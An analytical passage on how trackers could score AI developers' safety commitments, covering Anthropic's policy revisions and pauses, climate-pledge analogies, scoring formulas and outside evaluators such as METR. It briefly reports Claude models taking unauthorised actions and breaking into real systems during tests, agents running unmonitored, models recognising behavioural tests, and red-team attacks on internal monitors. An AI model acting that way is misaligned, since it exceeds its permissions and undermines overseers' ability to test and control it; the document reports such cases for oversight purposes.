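Critics doubt that competition justifies the change. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also points out that current law does not stop a company from weakening its own commitments. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

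GovAI was more favourable because it thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Much of this disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise when a pause became expensive. If so, the change removed a real safeguard, but otherwise the promise was giving governments and rivals false assurance. Nobody can test this now, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

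### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. In version 3.1, the company added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification. Version 3.4 contains a slightly stronger statement, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed situations. Because this describes an attitude, an outsider could hardly ever show that the company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

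One of the conditions may now be closer to being met. Anthropic ties the term "highly capable" to its threshold for automated research, which would be met if the pace of AI progress doubled largely because of AI itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in an amended prospectus on 10 November. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and said it was still evaluating the implications. If a highly capable model is imminent, half of the first situation now holds, but the other half probably doesn't, because OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength.

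On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Earlier in the year, it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, though *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

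These pauses count against the idea that a leading developer would lose too much by waiting alone. Investors didn't seem to mind the November pause, since Anthropic's shares jumped, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a six-week delay does far less commercial harm than a year-long one, and a single rise in the share price is weak evidence. A tracker should credit the pauses as conduct but not as a replacement for the old commitment, because a competitor or a government can't count on Anthropic to pause again when it is free not to.

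### If every developer waits

The best argument for a conditional promise, in which a developer agrees to hold back if its rivals do, is that it offers them something in return for their own restraint. It also avoids handing the lead to less careful companies. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without creating the necessary broader deliberation. It wanted several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

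OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind also expressed support for a pause under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute observed that none of the companies had committed to pausing first, and that their proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Whether conditional promises lead to action depends on how their conditions combine. In this invented example, each of four developers promises to adopt a costly safeguard once a certain number of the others have.

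| | A waits for | B waits for | C waits for | D waits for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Nobody | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | All four adopt it |
| Case 2 | 1 other | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | None adopts it |

In Case 1, A acts immediately, which satisfies B's condition, then C's, then D's. In Case 2, A adds one modest condition and nobody acts, even though the other three promises are unchanged. An unconditional promise by one leading developer can therefore reduce risk by much more than its direct effect, and dropping it can increase risk by more than that developer's own share.

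It is less clear that real companies respond to one another like this. By December 2025, eight of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting development. This could reflect Anthropic's example, but the companies that signed the Seoul text had a separate reason to include such conditions, because they had promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds.

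Amodei (2026) believes that acting first can influence rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. He nevertheless considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two views are compatible if rivals will copy easy practices, such as publishing a risk report, but not burdensome ones. In that case, a developer has more reason to make a long pause conditional on rivals' actions than to do the same for most of its safety framework.

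Competitor clauses also make more sense for some safeguards than for others. According to the argument from marginal risk, withholding a dangerous ability may achieve little if a rival already offers it. But if a company's own model might sabotage its research, a rival's carelessness does not reduce that danger. The same is true of the danger from stolen weights, unless the thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere. A tracker could accept a competitor clause that covers the release of a capability and mark down one that covers the whole framework.

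Promises that take effect together can avoid the deadlock in Case 2. The Paris Agreement entered into force only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined, so a country could ratify early without binding itself alone. AI developers could likewise sign a pledge to pause, which would take effect once, say, five of the six leading companies had signed. Each company could sign immediately, whereas promises to pause only after rivals do can leave everyone waiting. A tracker could give more credit for the joint pledge even before it took effect.

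### How countries revise their pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one, and a country may strengthen its pledge at any time. Lawyers generally read "will" as a strong expectation rather than a legal duty. No court can penalise a country that weakens its pledge, but trackers can lower its rating.

Until August 2021, Climate Action Tracker gave its lowest rating, "Critically insufficient", to any country that withdrew its pledge or formally declared that it would. It took withdrawal as a sign that the country intended to let its emissions grow without limit. A country that had never submitted a pledge got the same rating if it was actively disengaging from the agreement, and no rating otherwise. A government therefore couldn't avoid a bad rating by deleting its target. Companies can often avoid one this way, since 31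 percent of corporate climate targets disappeared without a reported result.

Brazil loosened its pledge less visibly. It first proposed to cut its emissions to 43 percent below 2005 levels by 2030, a figure it called indicative. Its December 2020 update kept that percentage, but a newer national inventory had raised the estimate of Brazil's 2005 emissions, so the same percentage cut allowed higher emissions in 2030.

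| Pledge | Cut from 2005 | Estimate for 2005 (billion tonnes) | Allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| December 2020 | 43% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 53% | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The 2020 update allowed Brazil to emit about 400 million tonnes more in 2030, a third more than before. To keep the original limit with the new baseline, it would have had to promise 57 percent:

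percentage needed = 1 − (emissions originally allowed ÷ new baseline)

Brazil corrected most of the difference in 2022 and the rest in 2023, after a change of government.

The 2020 update is partly defensible. If a better method raises the estimates for every year by a third, a 43 percent cut requires roughly the same changes to farms, forests and power stations as before, and the extra tonnes reflect only the change in method. But the temperature goal depends on how much countries actually emit, so an inventory that reveals higher emissions is a reason to cut more. Brazil had also stated its original target in tonnes, and other countries could reasonably have relied on that figure.

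When an AI developer changes a test, it may also need to change its target. Suppose a developer promises to halve its model's failure rate from 4 percent to 2 percent, then adopts a harder test on which the old model fails 6 percent of the time. A target of 3 percent on the new test may be just as demanding as 2 percent on the old one. To find out, the developer has to run both the old and new models on both tests. If it runs only the new model on the new test, people tracking the commitment can't tell whether it adjusted the target to match the harder test or made the target easier.

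### Scoring a promise that has changed

Suppose a developer promises 18 safety measures for the year, cuts the number to 14 in the autumn and delivers 14. It has met 100 percent of its revised target but 78 percent of its original one. The choice between scoring against the original or the revised target also affects developers that raise their targets, as a comparison of three companies shows.

| Developer | First promise | Final promise | Delivered | Score on final promise | Score on first promise | Score on highest promise |
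|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which lowered its target | 18 | 14 | 14 | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| B, which kept its target | 14 | 14 | 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C, which raised its target | 14 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 114% | 89% |

Scoring against the final promise hides A's shortfall and ranks C last, although C delivered the most. Scoring against the highest promise reveals A's shortfall but still lowers C's score for raising its target. Scoring against the first promise gives the most sensible order here, but a company could exploit it by promising little at first, because any score based only on attainment rewards promising less.

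A tracker could score each year against the promise in force when the year began and apply any changes from the following year. A would score 78 percent this year, and next year's score would start from 14. C would score 114 percent this year and then have to meet its new target of 18. The tracker would also need to show each cut separately, because otherwise A could lower its promise every December and start each year with an easier one. If a developer dropped its promise, the tracker could keep scoring the developer against the old text until the original deadline, similar to the climate rule for withdrawn pledges.

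### When a revision is a correction

Some promises should change, because a developer may discover that a test doesn't measure what it was meant to measure, or that a safeguard makes users less safe. Holding the developer to the old wording would then reward it for continuing a mistake. To judge a change, it helps to ask whether the developer would have made it if it had been on course to keep the original promise. Outsiders can't observe this, but they can look at when the change came, whether the stated reason concerns evidence or convenience, and whether the developer replaced the promise with something that serves the same purpose.

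In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to part of this standard, promising to try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It also keeps old goals online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, records a goal of finding ways around the company's own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company reported reaching the goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, and then removed it from the current Roadmap. Because the archive contains the original wording and date, readers can tell a completed goal from an abandoned one.

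The changelog of the Responsible Scaling Policy makes the direction of many other changes clear.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments of improvements made after initial training every six months instead of three | Looser |
| May 2025 | The security standard for dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can request outside reviews of Risk Reports | Stricter |
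| May 2026 | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers less severe disasters, but a model must replace a scarce expert instead of only helping significantly | Mixed |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, receive fully unredacted Risk Reports | Looser |

The direction of a change doesn't show whether it was justified. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It had also just completed a round of assessments three days late. The delay was trivial and the company disclosed it, so the explanation is believable, but the new schedule still allows a model to improve for twice as long between assessments.

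The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers would come mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. That may be correct, but a company that had failed to protect its models against insiders in time would have had reason to make the same change. Anyone tracking the commitment should therefore have asked what protection was in place on the day the wording changed.

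In July 2026, Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research, specifying that it would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Zinner reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private risk report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by 15 July, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Anthropic made the revision one week before that date, which looks suspicious. But it declared the threshold met four months later, under the narrower wording, which is some evidence that it had not rewritten the rule to avoid crossing it.

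## What a tracker can verify

METR could calculate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress only because Anthropic let it read a private version of its risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but didn't show how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

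A developer's practices can differ from its disclosures, and outsiders can check only part of either. A tracker based only on public documents measures disclosure, and anything it reports about practices is inferred.

### Fuel records and safety records

Climate trackers depend less on what governments choose to reveal. Burning a tonne of typical hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide in any country, so anyone with figures for fuel production and trade can estimate the emissions. If a country burns 50 million tonnes of coal but reports only 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from it, analysts can tell that about 40 million tonnes are missing. The fuel figures may come from the same government, but analysts can compare its trade figures with its trading partners' records. Emissions from farming and forests are harder to check.

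Safety work at an AI company leaves few traces that an outsider can measure.

| Question | Who can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Has the company published a framework? | Anyone |
| How does a released model respond to dangerous requests? | Anyone who can use the model |
| Did the company report all its test results? | Someone with access to its records |
| Do its monitors catch AI agents that misbehave inside the company? | Someone with permission to attack the monitors |
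| Could a thief steal the model's weights? | Someone with permission to inspect the security, who may be unable to publish the answer |

Testing a finished model doesn't answer the last three questions. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

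Models may also recognise common behavioural tests, so bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. Evaluators inside a company can at least compare test results with records of ordinary use.

### Why more reporting may not raise ambition

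Climate negotiators hoped that making countries report on their pledges would lead them to promise more. Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019), in *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*, identified six ways this could happen:

1. Officials who collect the data notice the gap between their country's promises and its policies.
2. International campaigners praise the leaders and shame the laggards.
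3. Opposition politicians, auditors and campaigners at home put pressure on the government, or sue it.
4. Other governments press the country to do more.
5. Poorer countries promise more once they can see that the promised aid is arriving.
6. The five-yearly review shows that the world is off track, which leads to calls for larger pledges.

Most of these require information that is complete, timely and comparable, and Weikmans and colleagues expected the Paris rules to fall short of that. Countries choose their own indicators of progress. A developing country can decide that it lacks the capacity for full reporting, and reviewers are not allowed to question that decision. It can then report three greenhouse gases instead of seven, plus any others that its pledge covers, so a country with a narrower pledge has less to report. Reviews also take a lot of work, by one estimate 153 working days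 for a single country if the experts visit it and 83 if they don't.

The reviewers check whether a country's report is clear, accurate, consistent, comparable and complete. They are not allowed to judge whether its pledge is adequate, so a country can do very well in the review while doing little about its emissions. Even a damaging review may not lead to a larger pledge. Weikmans and colleagues thought that a government on course to miss its target would probably concentrate on meeting that target. They thought a larger pledge was more likely when a country was about to beat its target, because campaigners could then argue that the target had been too easy.

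These were predictions, made five years before the first reports were due. Countries had submitted 140 of those reports by November 2026, which suggests that capacity was a smaller obstacle than the earlier record implied. The number submitted doesn't show that the reports raised any country's ambition.

UN reviewers cover nearly every country but can't say whether a pledge is enough. AI evaluators such as METR can say whether they think a company's risk is acceptable, but they can only review companies that let them in.

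### Scoring missing information

Every scorecard needs a rule for undisclosed practices. For example, a tracker with a list of 20 safety measures might confirm that a developer takes 10 and lacks 6, but find no evidence about the other 4. The last column shows the developer's score if it had also hidden that it lacks those 6.

| Treatment of unknown measures | Score | Score after hiding the 6 gaps |
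|---|---|---|
| Count them as absent | 10 of 20, or 50% | 50% |
| Leave them out | 10 of 16, or 63% | 10 of 10, or 100% |
| Give a range from worst to best case | 50 to 70% | 50 to 100% |

Wang and colleagues applied the first rule to the White House commitments, giving credit only for public evidence. This rule encourages developers to publish every good practice and gives them no reason to hide gaps. But it counts a secret precaution as missing, which is a serious fault in security scores because secrecy can be part of the protection. It also favours companies with the staff to document everything.

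Companies choose what to disclose, so if a tracker leaves out the unknowns, a developer could get a perfect score by publishing only its successes. A tracker that leaves them out is assuming that the developer takes undisclosed measures about as often as disclosed ones. That would be reasonable if the gaps were random, for instance because the tracker had run out of time.

A range is the most accurate of the three because it shows how much the tracker doesn't know. But it may not produce a ranking. A second developer that disclosed everything and took 12 of the 20 measures would score exactly 60 percent, in the middle of the first developer's range. The incentive also depends on which end people quote, since developers benefit from hiding faults if customers and journalists look at the top.

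The best compromise is probably to publish the range but rank companies by its lower end. This still rewards disclosure and lets readers see when a low score results from a lack of it. For weight security and similar subjects, a trusted inspector could confirm that a measure exists without publishing how it works.

### What METR has seen at Anthropic

Anthropic has given inspectors more access than any other developer has, although until recently it mostly showed them documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and some other material.

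A year later, three METR researchers still worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report when they assessed its section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, a tracker that used only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

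Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what the team publishes.

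A developer can still remove evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

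Readers therefore got a better-informed verdict but less of the reasoning behind it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on such judgements because a field can't develop safety standards from evidence that few people can see.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties. Its criticism of Anthropic's report shows that it will publish unwelcome findings, but nobody knows what it would do if a finding put its access at risk.

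### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but the programme that followed was narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has its own subject and terms. The table takes these from OpenAI's text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from two announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

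| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
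| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | The company's internal tests, during six weeks on site | Its view of the tests' scope and quality |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Lessons from the work, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Under the terms Apollo Research has published, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information is missing but not what it is.

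NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but thinks it plausibly meets the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. He also praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. For a tracker, the promise is partly kept, and the assessors' terms of access matter more than whether they are called "embedded".

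The staff time required may limit how widely this kind of inspection can be used. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, to study one kind of risk at one company. That is more than three times the estimate for a visiting review of a whole country's climate reports.

### When the more open company looks worse

Inspection uncovers faults, so a company that allows more of it can look more dangerous than one that allows none. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across some that the search had missed, and these led it to a fourth incident, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about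 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If Anthropic had not been preparing records for an outsider, its public count might have stayed at three.

The number of known faults depends on both how many exist and how hard anyone has looked:

faults found = actual faults × share that inspectors find

| | Actual faults | Share found | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open company | 10 | 60% | 6 |
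| Closed company | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The closed company has twice as many faults but appears three times as safe. A tracker that deducted points for every known fault would reward companies for keeping inspectors out.

METR's list of publications up to early November 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of another company's. These reviews are one reason more is known about Anthropic's weaknesses than about Google's or Meta's, but they don't show that Anthropic has more of them. Anthropic also discloses a good deal voluntarily. Its August report describes a case of AI agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, one of several disclosures that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

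A tracker can reduce the distortion by reporting how much access inspectors had alongside their findings, and by crediting companies separately for granting access. It should also compare companies on findings from similar inspections. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's earlier exercise at Anthropic was similar, so a tracker could fairly report that both companies' monitors had vulnerabilities. It couldn't report whose were worse, because the teams differed in size and METR attacked only some of Anthropic's systems.

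METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the closest thing so far to equal inspection. It covered the same four weeks at each company and the same danger, that AI agents used inside the company might start operating without its control. METR also noted wherever redacted information had mattered to its conclusions.

Equal access would not answer Cotra's other objection, that companies rarely make standardised, verifiable claims about risk. Inspectors could start by checking a narrow claim that every company makes in the same form, such as the share of planted attacks its monitors catch within an hour. Each company could publish this figure for readers to compare while keeping the attacks and monitors secret.

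## Combining the measures into a score

Even with comparable figures for every developer, the people building a tracker still have to choose a formula for combining them. Each formula favours a different kind of developer, and some that look balanced leave out something they were meant to reward.

### Three developers, three winners

Suppose a tracker lists 20 common safety measures and counts how many each of three developers has in place at the start and end of a year.

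| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place at the start | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Promised by the end | 18 | 8 | 11 |
| Reached | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Attainment (reached ÷ promised) | 89% | 100% | 118% |
| Level (reached ÷ 20) | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Growth since the start | 33% | 100% | 30% |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | 50% | 25% | 30% |

Each developer can publish a true figure that ranks it first. C leads on attainment because it promised only one new measure. B leads on growth because it started with only four measures, but it still ends the year with half as many as A. A leads on level and on the share of the gap closed, because it added four of the eight measures it lacked, while B added four of the sixteen it lacked.

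Small choices within a formula can also change the order. If the list had 40 measures instead of 20, A would have closed 14 percent of its gap, B 11 percent and C 10 percent, so B would overtake C even though neither had acted differently. If the tracker counted only new measures, A's attainment would drop to 67 percent (four of the six it promised) and C's would rise to 300 percent (three, when it had promised one).

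### When multiplication cancels the promise

A tracker might multiply stringency by attainment to reward developers for both making demanding promises and keeping them. Stringency here is the share of the 20 measures that a developer promised.

(promised ÷ 20) × (reached ÷ promised) = reached ÷ 20

Multiplying stringency by attainment cancels out the promise and leaves only the level. A's stringency of 90 percent times its attainment of 89 percent gives 80 percent, and A would still have scored 80 percent if it had promised one measure or all twenty. The result is a reasonable measure of what A has in place, and A can't improve it by rewording its promise. But A gets no credit for ambition or reliability, so it would be misleading to present the score as a combination of the two.

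Giving one factor more weight makes the score depend on the promise again, which creates bad incentives. Squaring stringency before multiplying rewards empty promises. A would score 72 percent, but could have raised this to 80 percent by promising all 20 measures and delivering the same 16. If the tracker squares attainment instead, it rewards overly cautious promises, because A would score 71 percent but could have reached 80 percent by promising only 16.

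### Other ways to count a promise

Capping attainment at 100 percent stops a developer from gaining extra credit by beating an easy target. The table shows the cap on its own and in two combinations.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped attainment | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of stringency and capped attainment | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Stringency × capped attainment | 80% | 40% | 55% |

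The cap alone still puts A last. The average produces a more sensible order, but a developer that promised all 20 measures and delivered none would get 50 percent. Multiplying by capped attainment avoids that, because it counts only measures that a developer both promised and delivered. C therefore gets credit for only 11 of its 13 measures. It would have received credit for the other two if it had promised them, so this formula removes the reward for promising less. However, it also lets a developer promise everything without risk, because a broken promise doesn't lower the score.

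A tracker could instead publish separate grades for level, stringency and attainment. Readers would see that developer A promised a lot and fell slightly short, while developer B kept a modest promise and still has few safeguards. Separate grades lose the least information, but they don't produce a ranking.

Another option is a minimum standard with some credit for kept promises. Suppose a developer needs at least 12 measures to pass, and its score is the number in place, plus half a point for each new measure it promised and delivered, minus half a point for each it promised and missed. A scores 16 + 2 − 1 = 17, C scores 13.5 and B fails. Developers gain on average by promising any measure they are more likely than not to deliver, so they have little reason to promise much less or much more than they expect to deliver. With a larger penalty for missed promises, they would promise only measures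 they were surer of delivering.

B doubled its safeguards and still missed the minimum, so the tracker would need to publish the count as well to recognize B's improvement. A developer could also meet the minimum without protecting its model weights, unless the tracker made certain measures compulsory.

### The Climate Action Tracker's averages

In its 2021 method, the Climate Action Tracker averages its ratings in stages. Analysts first average the ratings for a country's fair-share target and its climate finance, if they rate its finance. They average the result with the rating for the country's domestic target, and then average that with the rating for its current policies. Policies therefore make up half of the overall rating.

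| Element | Share of the overall rating | Japan | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | 1/2 | Insufficient | 1.5°C compatible |
| Target inside its borders | 1/4 | Almost sufficient | Highly insufficient |
| Fair-share target | 1/8, or 1/4 if finance is not rated | Insufficient | 1.5°C compatible |
| Climate finance | 1/8 | Critically insufficient | Not rated |
| Overall | | Insufficient | Almost sufficient |

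When a country's average falls between two categories, the Climate Action Tracker assigns the lower one, to encourage countries to act on all fronts. If we number the five categories from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best, Ethiopia averages 3.25, which the tracker rounds down to 3, "Almost sufficient". Rounding down is much milder than rating each country by its worst element, which would make Ethiopia "Highly insufficient" and Japan "Critically insufficient".

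The tracker rates policies and targets against outside benchmarks, so its overall rating has no separate score for attainment. A similar rating for the three developers would average stringency and level, giving A 85 percent, C 60 percent and B 40 percent. This avoids rewarding easy promises, but A could raise its score to 90 percent just by promising all 20 measures, without changing anything else. That risk is greater with AI developers than with countries because a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

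### Levels, trends and empty ranks

The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI), which Germanwatch and the NewClimate Institute publish every year, also gives credit for improvement. Greenhouse gas emissions make up 40 percent of a country's score, and renewable energy, energy use and climate policy make up 20 percent each. According to the CCPI's description of its 2026 method, each of the first three categories covers a country's current level, its past trend, and whether its current level and 2030 target are compatible with keeping warming well below 2°C. About 450 national experts assess climate policy.

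Germanwatch, NewClimate Institute & Climate Action Network's *CCPI Background and Methodology 2024* gives the four indicators in each category equal weight. Levels, five-year trends, the compatibility of current levels and the compatibility of targets therefore each make up 20 percent of the whole index, as does climate policy.

Which developer ranks first can depend on how the score weights and defines the trend. If level and percentage growth each made up half the score, B would come first with 70 percent, ahead of A with 57 percent, despite having the fewest safeguards of the three developers. If growth made up only a quarter, A would lead with 68 percent, and C and B would almost tie at 56 and 55. If the weights were equal but the trend were measured as the share of the gap closed, A would lead with 65 percent and B would be last with 33.

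The index measures more than half of its indicators relative to other countries, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A common way to build a relative score is to give the worst performer 0, the best 100 and everyone else a proportional score in between. On that scale, C would score 63 with 13 measures, because 13 is five-eighths of the way from B's 8 to A's 16. If A then dropped two measures, C's score would rise to 83 even though C's own measures hadn't changed.

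The index leaves its top three ranks empty to show that even the leading country is doing too little. In the 2027 edition, published in November 2026, Denmark is the highest-ranked country for the sixth year in a row but ranks only fourth. CCPI (2026) rates it very high on emissions and renewable energy, high on climate policy and medium on energy use. In the previous edition, no country did well enough in all categories to earn a "very high" rating overall, according to Germanwatch's *The Climate Change Performance Index 2026*.

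The ranks can also exaggerate small changes. Down To Earth reported that India fell from 23rd to 28th between the last two editions but kept its "medium" rating. India's rank depends on how close other countries' scores are to its own, so readers learn more from the rating and the score.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index grades nine AI companies on absolute standards, using 37 indicators in six domains. If each domain's weight were split evenly among its indicators, an indicator in a domain with few indicators would count for more than twice as much as one in a domain with many.

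| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Average weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | 4 | 4.2% |
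| Governance and accountability | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | Published rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, policy positions | 10 | 1.7% |

The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the measures within a domain, so the actual weights are unknown. Seven experts in AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, received the same evidence. Each gave every company a letter grade in the domains they reviewed, though not every expert reviewed all six. The Institute converts the letters to numbers on the US scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averages the six domains.

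| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
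| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Like the CCPI's empty ranks, the absolute scale makes clear that ranking first doesn't mean a developer's precautions are adequate. Anthropic came first with a C+. The Institute rounds scores down to letter grades, as the Climate Action Tracker does with its ratings, so a small difference can change a grade. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it had received the previous winter. The Institute's text gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, but the table shows a C.

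Reviewers who choose their own weights can give little weight to indicators that are easy to satisfy, such as answering the Institute's survey. With a published formula, a company could collect the easy points first. But when reviewers choose the weights, outsiders can't tell why they disagreed. Suppose a company deserves an A on one indicator and a D on another. A reviewer who puts 80 percent of the weight on the first would give it a 3.4, and a reviewer who does the reverse would give it a 1.6, even though they agree on the facts. The Institute also keeps individual grades confidential.

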